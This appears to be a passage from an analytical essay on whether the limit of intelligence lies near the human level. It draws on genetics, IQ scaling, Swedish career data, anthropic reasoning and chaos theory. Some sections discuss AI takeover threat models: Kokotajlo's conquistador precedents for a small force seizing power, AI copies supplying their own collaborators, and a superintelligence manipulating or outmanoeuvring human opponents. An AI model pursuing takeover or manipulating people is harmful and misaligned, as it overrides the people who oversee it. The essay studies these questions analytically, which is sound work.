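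These cases predate today's language models, and most are board games, which may be unusual. The productivity figures don't show how different the minds are either. Shockley suggested that publishing a paper requires several abilities that multiply together, such as choosing a good problem, working on it effectively and knowing when to stop. Someone 50 percent better at each of eight abilities would be about 26 times as productive (1.5^8). So Yudkowsky could be right that the minds are similar while AI Impacts is right that their results are very different. If a mind could be another 50 percent better than Einstein at each ability, its productivity would multiply in the same way.

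Alexander tries several ways of reconciling the two views. One is that people may use their brains very inefficiently for tasks like chess. He imagines a child who can use a powerful computer only to play Minecraft, and who builds a calculator out of blocks in the game. The calculator is slow even though the computer is fast. Some people may be better than others at applying their brain's full power to an unnatural task, so people could differ greatly at chess without having very different brains.

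If this is right, a machine could be much better than the human brain at abstract tasks, because a machine designed for mathematics wouldn't have to use equipment that evolved for moving through trees. But the explanation can't cover everything. Alexander notes that people's driving ability also varies widely, although driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains should already be good at.

Alexander thinks the explanation most consistent with the data, though shocking, is that humans are so far above other animals that even a wide human range fits into the gap. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Every human on the scale is well above the chimpanzee, yet Einstein is further above the average person than the average person is above the mouse. He compares this to whales, which vary in size by more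 than the difference between a bacterium and an elephant. Once their way of life rewarded size, evolution increased it very quickly.

Real measurements don't settle whether the scale should look like this. Encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). The measure is also a crude guide to intelligence, since some small monkeys score higher than gorillas.

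Alexander finds it encouraging that AI might take a long time to cross such a wide human range. But he also worries that if evolution moved that far in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. This would favour a limit far above humans if individual brains really had improved that much. Henrich's work offers another explanation for the apparent leap, in which brains improved moderately and culture accounts for most of the remaining gain.

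### One design in different states of repair

Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that differences in ability between similar brains are weak evidence of how hard it is to design a better one. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some can drive at hundreds of miles an hour and others can barely crawl. The slow ones have faults, such as a broken fuel tank, and someone could repair one in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already in it. Developing a fast car from a crawling one took engineers about two centuries, so the yard gives an amateur whose own car crawls little reason to expect that it will soon race.

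People may differ in the same way. Every child has some mutations that neither parent had. Most have no effect, but a few are harmful, and selection removes the mildly harmful ones only slowly. A person's mutational load is the number of harmful mutations they carry. If many of these mutations slightly impair the brain, people will vary in intelligence even though they share the same basic design.

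The standard formula for this balance is

q = u / s,

where q is the share of gene copies with the fault, u is the rate at which new faults appear in each generation, and s is the proportion by which one faulty copy reduces a person's number of children. Suppose u is 1 in 100,000 and s is 1 in 1,000. Then 1 percent of copies are faulty. If 5,000 genes affect the brain in this way and everyone has two copies of each, the average person carries 100 faults. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread around the average, is about 10, so most people carry between 80 and 120.

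The real numbers could be very different, and common variants that do little harm also contribute to differences in intelligence. But the example shows why Grace's point holds. The spread depends on how quickly mutations appear and how strongly selection removes them, so it would be the same whether better designs were easy to find, hard to find or impossible.

Grace uses the argument against the expectation that AI will pass quickly through the human range. She doesn't use it against a limit far above humans, and she says in the comments that AI far beyond human abilities is likely. But her argument does remove one kind of support for such a limit. If Einstein had the same design as everyone else with fewer defects, the gap between him and an average person shows the effect of removing defects, and that improvement stops once there are none left.

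Yet nobody has come close to having no faults. In the example, even the luckiest of the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived would have carried about 40. A person with none would be far outside anything in human history. So mutational load leaves some room above the best human even if evolution's design for the brain is the best one possible.

### A hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu has tried to estimate how large that room might be. Scott Alexander reports on Slate Star Codex that, by Hsu's calculation, genetic engineering taken as far as it can go could produce people "a hundred standard deviations above average" in intelligence. Alexander converts this to an IQ of about 1,000.

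Treating genes like coin tosses gives a figure of that size. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each adds the same small amount, and each person has an even chance of inheriting any one of them. The average person then has 5,000 favourable variants, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average, or 100 standard deviations. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, one genetic standard deviation is about 10.6 points rather than the usual 15, so 100 of them come to about 1,060 points.

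The result depends on how common the favourable variants are. If a share p of people have each variant, the maximum is √(N × (1 − p) / p) standard deviations above the average, where N is the number of variants. With p at one half and N at 10,000, this gives 100. With p at 99 percent, as in the example of harmful mutations, it gives about 10. Unequal effects also lower the figure, because a few large variants then account for much of the spread. Even 10 standard deviations is more than anyone has reached, since the best of a hundred billion people would be less than 7 above the average.

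A more serious problem is adding up effects far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Researchers estimate a variant's effect by comparing people who have roughly average numbers of favourable variants, which doesn't show what it would do in someone who already had thousands more. Height also depends on many variants of small effect, and its standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, so a person 100 standard deviations above the average would be almost 9 metres tall. Weight grows with the cube of height but bone strength only with cross-section, so the person's skeleton would fail long before they reached that height.

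Brains could run into similar problems. Two variants might each help by increasing the same chemical signal, but having both could do harm. A variant that improves test scores might also raise the risk of disease, and a larger brain would still have to fit through the birth canal. Some variants may be linked to higher intelligence only because they are more common in families that give their children more schooling.

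Animal breeding gives the best reason not to dismiss the estimate entirely. Chickens from a 2005 commercial line weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks as chickens from a 1957 line raised on the same feed. Breeders went far beyond the original range mainly by combining genetic variants that already existed. This growth came with trade-offs, as the heavier birds have more leg and heart problems. Breeding suggests that the genetic room above the best human is probably substantial, but the chicken results don't show whether a person could use all of it, and they fall far short of a hundredfold increase in weight.

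### Why IQ can't measure the distance

An IQ score shows how a person ranks relative to other people. Test designers give a set of questions to a large sample of people, rank the results and fit them to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98 percent of the sample. It doesn't mean that they are 30 percent more intelligent than someone who scored 100, and an IQ of 1,000 wouldn't mean ten times the average person's intelligence.

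On a perfect bell curve, the highest-ranking person out of eight billion would have an IQ of about 195. No population that could exist on Earth would be large enough for anyone's rank to correspond to an IQ of 1,000. Using such a score means assuming that each step of 15 points adds the same amount of ability, however high the score, which ranks can't establish.

Suppose race organisers scored runners the way IQ is scored, with 100 for the average runner and 15 points more for each standard deviation above that. A runner who scored 150 would be extremely fast, but nobody could use the score to work out the speed of a cheetah or a car. If a new shoe made everyone twice as fast, the organisers would recalculate the average and standard deviation, and every score would stay the same.

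Something like this has happened with intelligence tests. People's raw scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, which Muthukrishna and Henrich think their account of culture can help explain. But test designers repeatedly adjusted the scale to keep the average at 100, so someone who looked only at the published averages would think nothing had changed. For the same reason, Miles's prediction that aliens will have an average IQ of 100 doesn't show how intelligent they would be. On a test standardised for aliens, they would average 100 whether they were as intelligent as lizards or far beyond Einstein.

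Performance on some single tasks can be measured in real units. An average adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and memory champions can repeat more than 400. The ratio of about 60 to one is therefore meaningful, and a cheap computer can extend it to billions. It is weak evidence about general intelligence, because the champions practise special techniques rather than becoming better at everything. But on a task like this, unlike an IQ test, one can compare the best human performance with the best possible performance.

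## Why history seems to contain no superhuman schemes

A superhuman scheme is a plan that wins great power by foresight or manipulation that no ordinary opponent could match. Such schemes are common in thrillers, but historians usually explain how real rulers rose by pointing to armies, money, inheritance, alliances and luck. Some people take this as evidence about the limits of intelligence:

1. If much greater intelligence could bring an overwhelming advantage, the most intelligent people in history would have won great power by plans that nobody could counter.
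2. None of them clearly did.
3. So much greater intelligence does not bring an overwhelming advantage.
4. Either the ceiling is near, so that no mind could be much more intelligent than those people were, or the returns to intelligence are low.

Only the first explanation in step 4 concerns the ceiling. Most people who make the argument prefer the second.

### Geniuses without empires

The AI researcher François Chollet made the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes at length in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet wrote that if the quality of a brain determined how well it solved problems, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that had seemed unsolvable and "would take over the world". Because they don't, he concluded that people's environment limits them more than their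 brains do.

Mind Matters (2018) quotes Chollet's examples. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reported 124, scores similar to those of many mediocre scientists. Chollet also estimated that about 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and he doubted that many of them would solve a problem even a tenth as important as the one Watson solved.

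This comparison ignores the number of people at each level. On the usual scale, only about 12,000 people alive in 2017 would have scored 170 or more (Chollet's figure roughly fits a standard deviation of 16 points instead of the usual 15). More than 600 million would have scored between 120 and 140. Even if each person in the top group were a thousand times as likely to make a discovery like Watson's, the larger group would make over 50 times as many.

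In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't imply this, because it covers many environments, and Stalin's success in one doesn't show how he would have done in the others.

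Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, whether or not he can plan better than they can. Intelligence still matters on this view, but its benefits go mostly to groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, yet having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also says that a country's average IQ is strongly linked to how well it does, while a person's IQ is only modestly linked to their income. The comparison between countries is weak evidence, since richer countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores.

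A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted that people need collaborators but pointed out that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies with shared goals. Such an AI would supply many of its own collaborators, but it would still need people's trust wherever people controlled the money and weapons.

People in online discussions often point out that being good at puzzles doesn't give an aspiring dictator the followers, weapons and crisis that dictators usually need. Others suggest that most important decisions depend so heavily on missing information that much greater intelligence might raise the chance of success only from 45 to 48 percent. That difference would barely matter for a single decision, but if two rivals with those odds each made 1,000 separate decisions, the one with the better odds would have more successes about nine times out of ten.

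Returns can also be low because a project needs much more than thought. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a September 2026 column by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, uses the Manhattan Project as an example. Some of the world's best physicists worked at Los Alamos, but the laboratory accounted for only 4 percent of the project's almost $2 billion cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Mukunda argues that an advantage in thinking is not enough to build an army, a power grid or a supply chain overnight.

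Cost is a poor measure of how much each part mattered. The plants would have been useless without the physics, and better ideas could have made them much cheaper. Gas centrifuges, which engineers perfected after the war, enrich the same amount of uranium with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity needed for gaseous diffusion, one of the wartime methods. But the physicists could have built nothing without a government willing to pay for the plants. That dependence limits the returns to intelligence, and it would do so even if minds far more intelligent than any of those physicists were possible.

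Mukunda adds that discoveries get harder as a field matures. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But those researchers were all human, so the figure reflects what extra people of similar ability add, which may differ greatly from what a better mind would add.

### What people can show about minds beyond them

The first step of the argument uses the most intelligent people to judge what much greater intelligence could do. But even someone more intelligent than all but one in a billion people, about six standard deviations above the average, has a brain of roughly normal size that runs at normal speed. History therefore provides evidence about the returns to intelligence between an average person and Einstein, but none about minds beyond Einstein.

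In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with a brain 100 times the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's, thinking a million times faster than he did. Von Neumann could have achieved no more than he did even if such a mind would achieve an enormous amount, so his career is little help in working out whether it would.

Yudkowsky also gives a genetic reason why no human genius is likely to have had a fundamentally new ability. If an ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population has each gene, only about one person in 1,000 has all ten. Most of that person's children won't, so natural selection has little chance to build the ability up. Complicated abilities must therefore be shared by nearly everyone in a species, which fits Grace's picture of people as one design in different states of repair.

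The argument would have failed badly if someone had made it before humans existed. A biologist from another planet who studied African apes seven million years ago could have concluded that intelligence never brings overwhelming power. The most intelligent ape in a group might have found more food and chosen better allies, but strength and luck would also have affected its rank, and no ape would have dominated more than a few dozen others. Yet humans, who descend from those apes, now decide how much forest chimpanzees have left.

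This example shows that the inference can fail, but not how often. Dolphins and elephants are more intelligent than most animals around them, but neither has taken over its surroundings. If Skalse is right about language, humans owe their dominance less to better individual brains than to acquiring language, a step that may not be repeatable. One could reasonably conclude that greater intelligence alone would not produce another such leap. But the evidence for this comes from studies of language and culture, and the lack of genius emperors adds almost nothing to it.

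A plan made by a much more intelligent mind might also depend on facts that its opponents don't know. Yudkowsky imagines showing someone from 1517 the design of an air conditioner. They couldn't tell that it would cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Human schemers and their victims usually know the same laws of nature and many of the same tricks, so the victims can respond more easily.

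In chess, one person can sometimes beat a large group. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four strong players. The crowd had thousands of times as much brain tissue but couldn't combine it well. But both sides had the same pieces, could see the whole board and had to follow the rules of chess. A crowd losing to a politician could refuse to obey him, change the rules or arrest him.

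### Ability and success in Sweden

Better evidence about returns within the human range comes from Sweden, where the military used to test nearly every man at 18. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 with records of their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010.

The test of cognitive ability covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and scored his noncognitive ability, which included emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The table shows where the median chief executive (CEO) of a large company stood. Large companies had assets of at least 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion.

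| Measure | Position of the median large-company CEO |
| --- | --- |
| Cognitive ability | Top 17% |
| Cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height combined | Top 5% |
| Income | Top 0.1% |

About 17 percent of these CEOs were in the top 4 percent for cognitive ability, roughly four times as many as chance would produce. Noncognitive ability better predicted who became a CEO. The three traits together accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company CEOs received. Adams and colleagues also found that finance professionals earned more on average than doctors, lawyers or engineers, without having particularly high scores.

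*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the military's tests, among other measures, to study political office. It covers more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal councils or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won. Average ability rose at each step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament were selected for ability about as strongly as people in elite professions. Politicians also scored higher than their siblings, so family background can't explain the whole difference.

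Ability therefore helps people rise in Sweden but does not determine who gets to the top. The median large-company CEO is about 3.1 standard deviations above the average in income and 0.95 above it in cognitive ability. If both follow a bell curve, and these CEOs are typical of people with their incomes, the correlation between income and cognitive ability is roughly 0.3.

With a correlation of 0.3 between intelligence and income, the highest earner among a billion people would be six standard deviations above average in income but typically only 1.8 above average in intelligence, an IQ of about 127. The most intelligent person in the same billion would typically earn more than about 96 percent of people, but far less than the highest earner. If power works like income, we should expect little overlap between rulers and geniuses, even though more intelligence helps at every level.

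These studies can't show whether extreme intelligence brings extra returns. The military reported scores on a nine-point scale, and everyone above an IQ of about 126 got the top score. If IQs follow a bell curve, a sample of 1.3 million men would include only about two above 170 anyway.

### Three conquests by small forces

History may contain some counterexamples to the second step of the argument. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three European commanders who defeated much larger powers within a few decades of one another. Kokotajlo draws the lesson for AI that a small force can occasionally take over a large part of the world with only a moderate advantage. The table summarises his account.

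| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire | Key ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Began | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the end | Some Inca generals and puppet rulers | Rivals of the rulers he attacked |
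| Disease | Smallpox during the war | A plague before and during the invasion | No important part |
| Technology | Steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | The same, all new to the Incas | Better ships, armour and cannons, though some enemies had more guns |

Cortés reached Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000 people, asked to see the emperor and took him hostage in his own palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his landed to arrest him, he marched to the coast, defeated it and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 a revolt drove him out of the city with heavy losses, but he returned the next year with a large army of allies and captured it. Pizarro's plan was similar. He told the Inca emperor that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting and ruled through him for months.

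Allies explain a great deal of Cortés's success. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, and at least 98 percent of his army was local. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. In 1521, leaders in the allied city of Tlaxcala could have seen Cortés as part of their plan. Kokotajlo counts winning allies as part of the conquerors' skill. That is partly fair, but a skilled diplomat would have found far fewer people to win over in a united empire.

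Disease explains some of the rest. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlán after the revolt and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. It may well explain why Cortés's second attempt on the city succeeded, though not how he captured the previous emperor a year earlier. In Peru, a plague and a civil war had weakened the Incas before Pizarro met their emperor.

After readers raised the importance of disease, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk about the same cases, he also said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. His best evidence is Albuquerque, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Albuquerque wanted ports rather than whole empires, and ships and cannons made ports much easier to take.

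Technology was not enough by itself either. Kokotajlo asks whether 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He doubts it, and guesses that they would have lacked his skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

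If the advantage came from experience, the conquests were not superhuman schemes. Pizarro, who probably couldn't read, captured an emperor in much the same way as Cortés had 13 years earlier, so the method did not require a rare mind. But the conquests are evidence against the idea that a moderate advantage can bring only moderate power. In an unstable situation, a small group that was somewhat better armed and more practised than its opponents could come to rule millions of people.

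It is harder to judge how often this happens. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He says that the conquerors had few failures, and that the first two cases led him to predict a third before he had heard of Albuquerque. But some of the failures were serious. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the Spaniards sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Kokotajlo considers Albuquerque's plan complete by 1513, but Albuquerque failed to take Aden that year, so the Portuguese never fully closed the trade route through the Red Sea.

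### Luck, secrecy and lack of ambition

Luck makes superhuman schemes hard to recognise. If 1,000 equally able officers each have to win ten even gambles to become emperor, about one will succeed, and biographers will probably credit his genius. It is just as easy to overlook a real genius. A general good enough to win 80 percent of his campaigns has only about an 11 percent chance of winning ten in a row, so he would usually fail at some point and look like any other ambitious general.

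Someone might also have carried out a superhuman scheme without anybody noticing, since people who have been manipulated well think they made up their own minds. But great power is hard to hide, so a secret schemer would have had to control visible rulers from behind the scenes or rise in a way that looked ordinary. Historians can't rule this out, as is true of almost any conspiracy, but that is no reason to believe it happened. The possibility makes the lack of recorded schemes only slightly weaker evidence that there were none.

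Many of the most intelligent people have not wanted power. In 1952 Israel's government offered Einstein the country's presidency, a largely ceremonial post, and he declined. According to Science Norway, researchers who studied Swedish CEOs suggested that many of the most intelligent people may feel that the pressure and uncertainty of running a company are not worth the money.

Lack of interest can't explain everything, because some extremely intelligent people are ambitious. But the number of candidates falls quickly with each added requirement. About 12,000 people have an IQ of 170 or more. If one in 100 of them seriously wants to rule a country, and one in 100 of those has the charm, health and connections to try, that leaves about one person in the world. In earlier centuries the population was much smaller and most people never learned to read, so there would usually have been nobody.

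Some of history's greatest minds took part in public life, with good but ordinary results. Isaac Newton sat in Parliament and ran the Royal Mint, but he also lost a lot of money when South Sea Company shares collapsed in 1720. Von Neumann became one of the American government's most influential advisers on nuclear weapons, but his influence depended on officials who valued his advice and could have stopped listening. Careers like these are some evidence that returns to intelligence are limited within the human range.

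### How far the missing schemes should change the odds

The earlier example with invented probabilities gave a 34 percent chance that the ceiling is within a factor of 2 of the human level. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the missing schemes should change that figure:

P = 0.34a / (0.34a + 0.66b)

Here P is the revised probability of a near ceiling, a is the chance that history would contain no superhuman schemes if the ceiling is near, and b is that chance if the ceiling is not near. Suppose a is 99 percent, because a near ceiling leaves little room for such schemes. If b is 90 percent, P is about 36 percent, so the evidence barely changes the probability. If b is 30 percent, P is about 63 percent, which makes a near ceiling more likely than not.

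The choice between these values of b depends on how likely a superhuman scheme would have been in a world with a higher ceiling. For one to occur, returns to intelligence would have had to be steep already within the human range, and somebody near the top of that range would have had to want power, get an opening and succeed in a way that others recognised. If the probability of the first condition is 20 percent, and that of the second is 50 percent given the first, the chance of a scheme is 10 percent and b is 90 percent.

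For b to be as low as 30 percent, the two probabilities would have to multiply to 70 percent, so each would have to be at least 70 percent. Values that high are hard to defend because the correlation in the Swedish data is modest, the number of suitable candidates is small, and nothing in the lives of the most intelligent apes seven million years ago showed that much more intelligent minds were possible. The evidence supports a b near 90 percent, which raises the chance of a near ceiling from 34 percent to only about 36 percent.

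Even this small increase may be too large. The near-ceiling claim is about the gap between the best humans and the best possible mind. A human schemer relies on the gap between the best humans and their ordinary opponents, and that gap is the same size wherever the ceiling is. If Einstein was too close in ability to his neighbours to out-plan them, he would still have been too close in a world where far better minds were possible. So a and b should be nearly equal, and the absence of such schemes should barely change the 34 percent. The two values can differ a little, because steep returns up to the level of the best humans would make it slightly more plausible that much better minds could exist.

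The absence of superhuman schemes matters more for beliefs about returns. In the same example, if the ceiling is not near, the chance that returns are steep within the human range falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent once we learn that there were no schemes (0.2 × 0.5 / 0.9). History can't show whether returns stay low for minds beyond the human range, but experiments on how well AI persuades people directly test part of that question.

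### No visible aliens

Astronomers have found no sign of superintelligent aliens either. A probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If even one civilisation had built a superintelligence that wanted to spread, it could have reached Earth long ago. Someone might conclude that superintelligence is impossible.

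But a patient civilisation of human-level minds, or of machines no more intelligent than people, could perhaps spread through the galaxy at that speed too, so the empty sky needs an explanation even if the limit of intelligence is close to the human level. Life or technology may be extremely rare, in which case the sky would look empty wherever the limit was. Superintelligent aliens might also stay at home, or they might expand at nearly the speed of light, so that we would see them coming only shortly before they arrived.

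### An argument from being human

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, bases a prediction on the kind of mind each of us happens to have. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that an observer exists in a particular place, time or form. Pereira borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which an experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 in a later one. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, because if every recipient did so, 5,000 would win and only three would lose.

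Pereira applies the same reasoning to all conscious experience. He proposes that people should reason as if their present moment of experience were a random sample from all such moments, with larger minds counting for more. He then argues as follows:

1. If people create one AI that is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse, many more will follow.
2. Those AIs will come to have most of the conscious experience there ever is.
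3. A random moment of experience would then almost certainly belong to an AI, but ours belong to humans, so AIs probably do not have most of the experience.
4. So people will probably not create such an AI.

The argument is extremely powerful if we accept its assumptions. Suppose someone thinks a future with superintelligence is as likely as one without it, and that humans would have only a millionth of all experience in a future with superintelligence. Finding that they are human should then make them consider the future without superintelligence about a million times more likely than the other. It is suspicious that anyone could learn so much about the future of technology without studying any technology.

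Pereira considers several objections to the argument. Superintelligent AIs might simulate huge numbers of human-like minds, they might be few, or they might not be conscious and so have no experience to count. He finds these objections unconvincing but accepts that they could weaken the conclusion.

The sampling rule is the weakest part of Pereira's argument. He gives larger minds more weight because animals greatly outnumber people, so without the weighting it would already be surprising to find oneself human. He admits that nobody knows whether the weighting is enough. If there are 2 trillion fish, for example, each of the 8 billion people alive would need about 250 times as much experience as a fish for humanity to have as much as all fish combined.

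Other rules remove the result. Under one rival, the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for worlds that contain more observers. If we weight observers by how much experience they have, a future with a million times as much experience starts out a million times more likely, which exactly cancels the effect of finding yourself human. Strangely, though, this rule can also make people nearly certain that the universe is enormous before they look at it. Another option is to sample only from minds that don't yet know whether superintelligence will exist. A superintelligent AI would know, so finding that you were not one would be no surprise, however many there were.

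Even if every step is sound, the argument concerns what will exist rather than what could exist. Pereira says it identifies no particular obstacle to superintelligence. People might destroy themselves first, or such an AI might be much harder to build than many expect. In either case, the limit of intelligence could still be far above humans.

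## How much room different tasks leave above human performance

The room above humans on any single task is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible one. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that this gap can be small for two opposite reasons. People may already do the task almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or the task may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly, as with picking the winning numbers a week before a fair lottery. They accept that many other tasks leave ample room. The claim that the limit of general intelligence lies close to humans therefore depends on how many of the tasks people care about are like these two.

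A task can leave little room above human performance on one measure and a lot on another. A careful typist copies a page with hardly any mistakes, so no mind could be much more accurate, but a machine can copy a whole library while the typist finishes the page.

### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Heninger and Johnson's main examples of hopelessly hard tasks involve chaotic systems, in which any error in the starting measurements grows exponentially. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force and every position in nature. Heninger and Johnson answer that such an intellect would need perfect measurements. Instruments have finite precision, and heat and quantum effects add noise that no amount of thinking can remove.

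A simple formula gives the length of a useful forecast:

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε)

- T is how long the forecast stays useful.
- ε is the error in the starting measurements.
- Δ is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful.
- 1/λ is the time in which an error grows e-fold, or by a factor of about 2.72.

If a better instrument makes ε a million times smaller, T grows by about 14 of these e-fold times (ln 1,000,000). That holds for every system the formula describes, but the practical result varies greatly.

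| System | Time for an error to grow e-fold | Extra forecast from a millionfold gain in precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pinball, if each bounce multiplies the error by five | 0.6 of a bounce | Fewer than 9 bounces |
| Large weather systems, if errors double every three days | 4.3 days | About 60 days |
| Orbits of the inner planets | About 5 million years | About 70 million years |

Chaos therefore prevents large improvements on human performance only when errors grow quickly compared with how far ahead people want to plan. The solar system is chaotic, but its errors grow slowly enough that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

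The 60-day figure for weather is probably far too high. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why with an argument the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts are useful for 7 days, and the width of the boxes is then halved. The model now includes smaller swirls of air, but errors in smaller swirls grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Halving the width again adds 1.75 days, and so on. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), which never exceeds 14 days however small the boxes get.

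Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion strictly imply such a limit. If they do, the best possible forecast of a particular day's weather reaches about twice as far ahead as the forecast in his example, and no superintelligence could predict in March whether it will rain on a given afternoon in May. It could still work out how often it rains in May. Heninger and Johnson note that the long-run statistics of simple chaotic systems are predictable, though in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably.

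Recent AI weather models show why estimates of such limits should not be trusted too much. One earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would take about 10^30 years of records. The AI models learn from about 40 years, and on many measures they now beat the best physics-based models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this success to what the training data leave out. They trained neural networks on a small artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times better than a network trained on everything. It had learned how the fast variables usually affect the slow ones without picking up the rapid growth of errors in the fast ones.

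Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. Ignoring the right details therefore made the forecasts more accurate than including them would have. But models that skip the small scales fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, so the slow growth of errors inside them is poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere.

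In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, an AI model, to forecast the weather from 732 starting times in 2020. They repeatedly compared each forecast with the real weather and slightly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error at ten days than the originals. In 61 cases with longer adjustments, the forecasts remained better than the originals for about 33 days.

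The adjustments relied on knowing the outcome, so nobody could have made them in 2020. They also partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent. Their result shows that starting conditions exist from which a model can follow the real weather for a month. Finding those conditions in advance may be impossible for any mind, a question Vonich and Hakim leave open.

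### Steering what nobody can predict

People can sometimes reach a goal despite a limit on prediction. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, part of the same AI Impacts project, argues that a player's skill has a ceiling because the ball's path becomes unpredictable after about 12 bounces. If each bounce multiplies the error by five, an error the width of an atom grows to more than 2 centimetres in 12 bounces, nearly the width of the ball. A commenter objects that the argument concerns an idealised table with nobody playing. Good players catch the ball on a flipper and aim again, so they rarely need to predict 12 bounces.

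Heninger and Johnson also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make precise long-term manipulation harder. But AI Impacts notes elsewhere that people could be unpredictable and still be controllable. To control a chaotic system, a controller has to correct errors faster than they grow. For example, a cyclist corrects a wobble before it becomes a fall, even though nobody could predict where the bicycle would go without a rider.

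Steering requires ongoing contact, however. A manipulator who talks to someone every day can correct mistakes, while a plan that has to work for years without adjustment depends on the initial prediction being right. Chaos therefore makes it doubtful that a superintelligence could foresee every move of a hundred opponents, but the superintelligence might still outmanoeuvre them by reacting well.

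### How much prediction is left to gain

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that uncertainty limits every forecaster but denies that humans are therefore near the limit. His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The organisers called the best participants superforecasters.

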